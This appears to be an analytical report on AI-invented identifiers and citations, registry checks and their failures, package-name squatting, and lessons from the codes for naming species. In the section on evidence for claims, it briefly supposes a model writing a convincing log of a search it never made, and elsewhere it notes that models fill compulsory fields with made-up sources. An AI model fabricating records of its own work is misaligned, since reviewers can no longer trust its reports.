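Indexes of scientific papers have gaps too. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reviewed 326 doubtful references from surveys of AI research and found 19 real works missing from the indexes. An index can also list a work under a damaged title. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) gives the example of a paper whose title in Semantic Scholar was missing its last three words, "language generation tasks". A strict title comparison would not match that entry to a reference with the full title.

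Registries are most likely to be missing new and obscure names, which are also the names models have learned least about. A strict check is therefore most likely to reject correct answers about these names, and users have the fewest other ways to find those answers.

### Invented names that somebody registers

Software developers build programs from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. Anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI, the main registry for the programming language Python, or npm, the main one for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name and put harmful code there, and the invented name will then pass a check that it exists in the registry.

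Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and found 205,474 different invented names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly downloadable models.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test with the same questions and five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only openly downloadable model, fell in the middle. The best models of early 2026 therefore did about as well on this test as the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so registering just one of them could affect users of any of the five.

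Churilov then found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) in about six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of them, so some of the others may belong to researchers or to people trying to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

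The list of names that all five models invented was on a public website during those six months because Churilov had accidentally left it there. Only one of the 104 names on the final list was registered in that time, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect from publishing the list.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found a much higher figure in a small test of older models that developers can run themselves. Their detector flagged 179 package recommendations as invented, and 90 of these used names that were already on PyPI. But many of the 90 were probably not inventions. "PIL" accounted for 36 of them, and it is the correct name for loading a well-known image library in a program, although the package itself is called Pillow. Churilov excluded such cases, so the 1.1% is better evidence of how often people register names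 that models have invented.

Scientific registries can also contain things that do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* found a Google Scholar entry for a paper supposedly presented at a 2024 computational linguistics conference, but the conference had no such paper. When GBIF updated its copy of ZooBank, it accepted two records that had no scientific name, and it now lists both as genera called "." (a single full stop).

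There seems to be no known case of anyone registering an AI-invented species in ZooBank. It would be easy, but an attacker has much more to gain from registering a software package that people will install than from registering a made-up species.

### Names that change their meaning

A name can stay official while biologists change which organisms they use it for. Until 2015, for example, ornithologists used *Strix butleri* for an owl that lives in eastern Egypt, but they now use it for a different owl that lives in Oman.

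Suppose an AI system has learned from older bird books and writes that *Strix butleri* lives in eastern Egypt. A checker that compares the name with the registry will find a perfect match. The statement was true as ornithologists used the name in 2010, but it is false as they use it now. To catch the error, somebody has to know when the source was written and which owl its author meant. ZooBank cannot settle this, because the animal code leaves the limits of species to taxonomists.

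Synonyms cause a simpler error, which is counting one species twice. A system that compiled a list of local wasps from several papers might include both *Trichopria aequata* and *T. isis*, which zoologists now think are the same species. An existence check would confirm both because both are official names. A database that records synonyms would help, but it has to rely on somebody's opinion about which species are distinct, and that opinion may change.

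A name can also officially refer to two different groups, as *Ficus* does to figs and snails. If a model attributes a fact about the snails to the figs, the name will still pass the check in either database.

Medical vocabularies change as well. In Born and colleagues' tests without a search, about 4–5% of the distinct codes that models gave were real but had been withdrawn. An existence check would accept these unless it also checked whether each code was still active. The models also gave codes from extensions to SNOMED CT that particular organisations maintain for their own use. Opus 4.6 gave some from Britain's National Health Service and others from Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. Whether a check counts such codes as nonexistent depends on which edition of SNOMED CT it uses.

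### Checkers that make mistakes

A checking program can report that a record is missing when the registry has it. In August 2026 the consultancy Tesseract Academy requested 50 genuine ZooBank records and got a "not found" error for every one. ZooBank was blocking unfamiliar programs to prevent excessive traffic, and its website sent them the error code it normally uses for missing pages. Tesseract Academy mistakenly reported that ZooBank's links were broken. After the registrar added the consultancy's computer to an approved list, all 50 links worked.

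The consultancy then requested a ZooBank number that nobody had registered. The site redirected the program to a search page and returned a success code. A program that checked only these codes could therefore reject 50 real names and accept an invented one.

Jeong made a similar mistake at first. Some databases had temporarily refused requests because the program was sending too many, and the program counted each refusal as a missing record. This made invented citations seem more than ten times as common as they were.

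İlter had to withdraw a much larger claim, made in January 2026, that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research did not lead to an existing work. His program had read the citations from PDF files, where spaces between words sometimes disappear, so it often took the text after a DOI to be part of the DOI. In November he repeated the audit using the papers' original source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Of the 939 citations the first audit had labelled phantoms, he could trace 731 to the papers' bibliographies, and none of those was fabricated. The first program had also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

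Two of the 13 would have passed even a reliable lookup of their numbers. One cited a well-known 2023 paper, "Self-Refine", with the correct preprint number but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Comparing titles may not catch such references either. *Hallucination Detector* reports that its tool missed six fabricated citations in a test, all with titles that closely matched real papers. The tool accepted four of them on the title alone, even though the author names matched poorly or it had failed to read them.

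*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is the fullest comparison of checkers so far. It uses 2,526 references, some genuine and the rest with 14 kinds of error, such as swapped authors, a title with one word changed, or a real DOI for a different paper. The table shows how some of the checkers did on the main set of 1,119 references. The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how many flags would be right if 2% of the references in a set of papers were false.

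| Checker | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Flags that are right at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, free to use a lookup tool | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4% |
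| Lookup program first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

DOI lookup missed over three-quarters of the false references, presumably because most of them had a genuine DOI or none at all. With a lookup tool, Sonnet caught almost all the false references, but it also raised roughly three times as many false alarms. Kim and colleagues explain that models with such tools tend to flag a reference as soon as one database lacks it, although every database lacks some real papers. Models working from memory had particular trouble with new papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in the main set, but 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025.

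The combination in the last row did far better. An ordinary program compares each reference with several databases and passes only the unclear ones to the language model. But Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper limit. In addition, most of the false references were artificial. Even with these advantages, about two out of three flags would be false alarms if only 2% of references were false. An editor who automatically rejected papers with flagged references would accuse many honest authors.

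The results also depend on what counts as a false reference. Some of the errors in the test are references to real papers with a wrong detail, such as the wrong conference. If those do not count, the lookup program does better alone than in the combination.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an AI system writes 1,000 identifiers, of which 800 are right, 120 are nonexistent and 80 are mismatched. The registry lacks 5% of the right identifiers, and none of the nonexistent ones matches a record by chance.

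| | Right | Nonexistent | Mismatched | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI system wrote | 800 | 120 | 80 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Accepted after an existence check | 760 | 0 | 80 | 840 | 9.5% |
| Accepted after a label check as well | 760 | 0 | 10 | 770 | 1.3% |

The existence check removes all 120 nonexistent identifiers, along with 40 correct ones that the registry lacks. All 80 mismatched identifiers pass, so their share of the accepted answers rises from 8% to 9.5%. A label check that catches 70 of them lowers that share to 1.3%.

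In a more crowded registry, a third of the nonexistent identifiers might match a record by chance, as with eight-digit PubMed numbers. The existence check would then accept 880 identifiers, 120 of them (13.6%) wrong. If the label check caught the same proportion of wrong identifiers as before, 775 identifiers would remain, 15 of them (1.9%) wrong. Crowding therefore matters much less when the software also compares labels.

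The example leaves out two of the problems above. It assumes that the label check never rejects a right answer, and it counts an identifier as right if it belongs to the thing the system named, even if the system's claim about that thing is false.

### The errors that remain

Errors that remain after the checks will be harder for readers to spot than the average error before checking. The checks remove identifiers that lead nowhere or to something plainly different, so the wrong ones that pass tend to look right. In one case, Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5 for the details of a paper, and it returned a different paper by the same first author, from the same year and on the same disease. A reader who followed the link would find a real article on the expected subject, and would have to compare the full titles to notice the mistake.

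Most readers do not follow the link. In a user study of AI chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. The rates for the other chatbots were lower.

Two experiments suggest that references raise trust even when they are bad. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate its answers. Some answers had no citations, some had relevant ones, and others had links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with relevant citations most, those with random links less, and those with no citations least. They checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any.

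Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Adding reference links made people trust AI search results more, and the increase was about the same whether or not the links were valid.

There is also some evidence that sources make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. A reference may help people who are willing to check it, but it may mislead others.

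None of these studies directly tested whether people trust a working link to the wrong source more than a broken link. The random links in Ding and colleagues' experiment come closest to mismatched citations, because they came from real search results on other subjects. Li and Aral grouped broken links with irrelevant ones. A working link to the wrong source is probably more misleading for someone who clicks on it, since a broken link shows that something is wrong. Jeong hypothesizes something similar about citations of the wrong paper.

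Supporters of registry checks can reply that a few convincing errors are better than many obvious ones, especially if most people never click the links. In the invented example, two simple checks reduce 200 errors to 10. Real tests, such as Rao and colleagues' test of their link checker, also show large reductions.

This reply is convincing for nonexistent identifiers and for most mismatched ones, as long as the checks don't all depend on the same faulty data. A label check won't help with a newly named beetle if the software looks up both the name and the label in a copy of ZooBank that is 17 months old. Comparing several databases helps. When only one database lacks a reference, Kim and colleagues recommend having a person review the reference rather than flagging it as false. In the invented example, a person who reviewed the 160 identifiers missing from the registry would find that 40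 were right.

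## Which naming rules could be applied to AI claims?

Registry checks miss some errors that a person can find only by reading the source or examining the specimen. The nomenclature codes require authors to publish what a later reader needs to find these errors. The table shows what similar requirements might look like for AI-written claims. The codes do not cover such claims, so a journal, a database or a developer would have to adopt each rule. The entries marked "extrapolation" are analogies with the codes, not anyone's published policy.

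| Naming rule or practice | Equivalent for an AI claim | Who could run it | Main cost | Status for AI claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name needs a description | Each identifier comes with its official label and a specific claim | Developers, databases | Low, since software compares labels | Label checks in use |
| A species name needs a type | The claim points to a saved specimen, dataset, sequence or log | Museums, data archives | High for specimens, low for files | Proposed for zoology papers |
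| A fungal name needs a number before publication | The evidence goes on record before the report appears | Archives, or a new registry | Staff to deal with mistakes and floods of entries | Extrapolation |
| An index cannot replace the original | The claim cites a passage, not a search result or summary | Journals, developers | Access to full texts, time to read them | Extrapolation |
| Errors are correctable, omissions are not | Software returns incomplete claims and queries faulty ones | Journals, databases | Some honest work comes back | Extrapolation |
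| Plant lists keep rejected names | Known false names and references stay on file | Databases and indexes | Specialists' time | In use for plant names |

### Claims that somebody can check

A rule against identifiers without labels would be the easiest to apply, and it has the best evidence behind it. Most of GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology codes were real codes for something else, and software can catch those errors by comparing labels. But the claim itself must also be specific. "Gene X is involved in disease Y" resembles the failed diagnosis of the *Crepis*, which listed the features that differed without saying how they differed. A reader can test "People with disease Y have less of the protein that gene X encodes." Software can detect an empty field, but a person has to judge whether a claim is specific enough, and botanists need committees to decide their own borderline cases.

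A language model can invent a specific claim as easily as a vague one, so even a specific claim needs something like a type specimen. After their journal nearly published a review with invented references, Kharchenko and colleagues proposed that zoological journals send a paper to reviewers only after its authors have deposited their raw data in a public archive, given a museum number for every specimen they mention, and supplied their code with a log from running it. Journals would immediately reject a paper without specimen numbers.

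The specimen numbers are the most useful part of the editors' proposal because a reader can ask the museum for the object. Models learn formats easily, so requiring collection coordinates in a fixed format may do little to make random numbers harder to generate, as the editors intend. Their claim that AI is bad at producing consistent raw data is also doubtful, since they warn that it writes code that draws perfect graphs from fake datasets.

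Many AI claims have no specimen behind them. For a calculation, the equivalent would be the data and the code. For a fact from a database, it would be a copy of the record as it stood when the model retrieved it. Ordinary software would have to save the copy, since a model could write a convincing log of a search it never made. The copy would show only where the claim came from, much as a type specimen shows which organism a name belongs to without proving that the species is distinct.

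The rule against citing an index in place of the original publication carries over well to AI claims. A botanist who moves a species to another genus must give the page where the older name appeared, and IAPT's code recommends printing that reference directly after the new name instead of in a bibliography. For an AI system, the equivalent of an index might be a search result, another model's summary or a Google Scholar entry, and some Google Scholar entries are for works that do not exist. If the system had to point to the supporting passage, a reader could check a claim in a minute or two. But a strict rule would also exclude a good deal of true information, because many papers are behind paywalls and much of the older taxonomic literature has not been digitised.

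Registering evidence before publication would stop people from adding it after a challenge. But unless registration were compulsory, as it is for fungal names, readers could infer little from a missing entry.

### Errors and omissions

Botanists forgive a wrong date in a reference but not a missing page number, because readers can correct an error more easily than an omission. Some AI errors fit this pattern. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of his 2021 preprint, but the reference gave *Nature* as the journal and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors said a language model had suggested the reference. The journal was able to correct it in March 2026 because the name and title still led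 to one work.

Other AI errors show the opposite pattern. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, models that could look up references while searching were better at filling gaps than at correcting details from the wrong paper. Gaps are easier to notice than wrong details in a reference that looks complete. A sensible version of the rule would treat an error as correctable only if the remaining details still identify the right source. The botanical code similarly rejects most references to the wrong work.

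Another risk of compulsory fields is that a language model may make up an entry, as some did when Naboulsi asked for sources, whereas a botanist without a type specimen can look for one or give up. A form for AI claims would need a "none found" option, and developers would have to avoid penalising a model for using it. The claim could then stay in the report, marked as unsupported.

### A report of a new fungus

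Suppose an AI system analyses DNA from coffee leaves, with people doing the laboratory work, and writes a report claiming a new species of *Trichoderma*. The species in this invented example has no name, because a made-up name might start to circulate. The table lists what the record for this claim would need to include. The last three items go beyond what the botanical code requires for a new species.

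| Part of the record | Required by the code? | What software could verify | What a person would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and registration number | Yes | A repository issued the number for this name before publication | Whether the name breaks any other rule |
| Description or diagnosis | Yes | The text is there and mentions features | Whether the fungus has those features |
| Type specimen or inactive culture | Yes | The collection exists, its online catalogue (if any) lists the number, and the report states that a culture is inactive | Whether the type is there and is the fungus described |
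| Place, date and collector | In part | The coordinates lie in the stated country and the dates are in order | Whether anybody collected it there |
| DNA sequences | No | The accession numbers exist and their records name this specimen | Whether the DNA came from the type |
| Data and code for the family tree | No | The code runs and gives the same tree | Whether the analysis includes the right relatives |
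| References to other work | No | The works exist and the details match | Whether they support the claims |

Software could do some of the checking in minutes. A simple search would have shown that the first publication of *Trichoderma botryosum* lacked the required statement that the culture was inactive.

Even so, an invented fungus could pass most of these tests. A forger could register the name, submit a made-up sequence to a database and supply code that produces a tree from it. The collection's catalogue entry is harder to fake because someone at the collection has to make it. A journal could therefore ask the collection to confirm that it has the type before publishing the name. The animal code already requires a neotype, but not a holotype, to be in an institution by the time of publication. These checks would give curators more letters to answer and delay some papers.

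If the laboratory had kept only the sequence, the AI system could still report the sequence and where it came from, but it could not make a species name official. In either case, mycologists would still have to decide whether the fungus is a separate species.

### Zombie names and a global register

The Edinburgh botanists keep names they cannot trace on file, under a status they created called "deprecated", instead of deleting them. According to the WFO Plant List's *Concepts* page, which explains how the World Flora Online list works, editors use this status when they think a name arose by mistake and cannot find a publication, a type or a common usage that would show what it means. They record the reason where possible. If two records turn out to be for the same name, the editors merge them but keep both identifiers.

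Editors apply the label "deprecated", which is not a status in the botanical code, to more than false names. They also apply it to the names of some groups between genus and species that their own classification does not use. Other botanists may properly use these group names, so a program that rejected every deprecated name as an invention would make mistakes.

An index of scientific papers could keep a record of false references in the same way, so that the next editor who meets one doesn't have to search for it again. This would help most with inventions that recur, such as the package names that all five of Churilov's models made up, and would help little with a reference that a model invents only once. Each entry would also need a date, because an invented name can later become official. If a botanist publishes *Taraxacum acutifolium*, which ChatGPT once invented, an old warning against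 it will be wrong. There seem to be no published figures on how much work the deprecated status saves.

The WFO Plant List also has a partial remedy for names that change their meaning. An identifier such as wfo-0000615907 refers to a name, while wfo-0000615907-2022-12 refers to the use of that name in the list's December 2022 classification. An AI system that cited the longer form would show which classification it relied on. Similar identifiers for birds would let a reader tell which owl a report meant by *Strix butleri*. But the list does not define the limits of each species, so readers have to infer them from the names that its editors group together.

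The Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh botanists considered giving a language model a list of plant names to work from. They concluded this would not be enough, because everybody else's models would go on inventing names and the botanists would still have to deal with those names. They think the only real solution is an official global register of scientific names. They write that taxonomists have resisted the idea for many years, but that it now looks inevitable.

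A complete register of plant names would let anyone who checked it reject a missing name at once, though it wouldn't help people who didn't check. It would have to include old names as well as new ones, because a model can generate an invented name credited to a Victorian botanist. The World Flora Online list, with about 1.5 million names, would be a good start, but it has no official force. The Madrid Code keeps registration voluntary for plants, so a compulsory register would need a vote at a later congress.

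### What journals and preprint servers do

Some penalties for unchecked AI output are already in force. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. He based the ban on an existing rule that each author is responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it (announcement reprinted in FlowingData, 2026). The evidence can be a nonexistent reference or a leftover comment from the model, such as a note telling the authors to replace the sample figures in a table.

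Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would need a reputable peer-reviewed venue to accept each paper before arXiv would take it. In July, Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv sets this condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and typically drops it after three peer-reviewed papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with software and through readers' complaints.

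According to Naddaf and Quill, Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain invented references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject them or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and there is no sign of wider misconduct. Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor problems. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over false references and does not let authors resubmit the work.

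Some proposals are harsher. Kharchenko and colleagues want journals to be able to ban authors for life if they used AI without declaring it. The ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini suggest treating nonexistent references as research misconduct when the references serve as a study's data, as in a review that bases its conclusions on the works it cites.

Severe penalties make false accusations more serious. *Nature*'s journalists used a company's software to pick out the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, then checked them by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that apparently doesn't exist, but the suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 cases were unclear. The International Conference on Learning Representations, an AI conference, used software to screen more than 700,000 references before its 2026 meeting, which left 9,000 to check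 by hand. Checking those would take 750 hours at five minutes each.

Evidence on whether screening works is mixed. The company behind *Nature*'s analysis says its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. But Zhao and colleagues found that most of the unmatched references in bioRxiv preprints remained after journal publication. Both could be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals later published, so their figure leaves out any papers rejected over their references. The company also sells the software, and the journals that tried it may have had unusually bad submissions.

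Nobody seems to have counted false references on arXiv before and after the ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the integrity researcher Reese Richardson said that the site would have to judge thousands of papers a year and answer appeals. He argued that authors would have little reason to change if it punished only a few. The ban may also mainly affect beginners. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv papers with false references had senior authors who had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors.

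Peer review alone has not stopped the increase. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a leading conference on computing education and 17 in those for 2026. The researchers had to examine 464 candidates to confirm 30 cases across all the venues they studied. In one of the 30, the title and venue were real but every author was wrong. A botanist might call that a correctable error, but an editor could take it as proof that nobody had checked the reference.

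arXiv has also tried to limit volume. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a cap on submissions from 1 October as a stopgap. Submissions had nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and had generated almost 9,000 requests for support that month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) explained that the cap was two papers a month for each submitter, not each author, so members of a large team could take turns.

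Submissions to the preprint server rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The server's author cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell. A registry that accepted AI claims without review would probably need a similar limit.

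### Where the comparison breaks down

The codes mainly govern how new names are created, whereas AI systems mostly use existing names. If a botanist breaks the rules when proposing a name, the name does not become official. An AI system that mislabels a wasp as *Apis mellifera*, the honey bee, is misusing a name that stays official despite the error. The rules for moving a species to another genus are a closer model because they specify how an author must cite something already published.

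Denying a name official standing also works only on people who care about standing. Gardeners used *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis* although the name never had official standing. The Edinburgh botanists expect false names to turn up in environmental impact assessments, shipping manifests and lists of ingredients, whose readers seldom consult a nomenclature code. A journal can reject an AI-written report, but whoever submitted it can still post it online, where other models may learn from it. arXiv can hold authors responsible because their names are on their papers, but a chatbot's answer to a private question has no named author.

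The codes can leave later scientists to judge whether a claim about a species is true, partly because a mistaken species name usually does little harm in the meantime. Entomologists took 136 years to report that the type specimen of *Aradus caucasicus* was the wrong bug. But a doctor who reads that a drug treats a disease may act on it the same day. For claims like that, preserved evidence is useful only if somebody examines it before anyone relies on the claim.

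Few people are available to do that. World Flora Online's *WFO’s June 2025 release* (2025) credits 238 scientists, including 34 active editors, who added 9,439 names in six months and updated 216,491 records. The Edinburgh botanists expect many thousands of invented names, which would add to that work.

The naming codes save specialists' time by making the author supply the evidence, and journals could do the same by having software return incomplete reports before an expert sees them. But a language model can complete a false record almost as easily as a true one. The reports that reached the experts would be well documented but could still be false, so somebody would still have to ask the museum whether it holds the specimen described.
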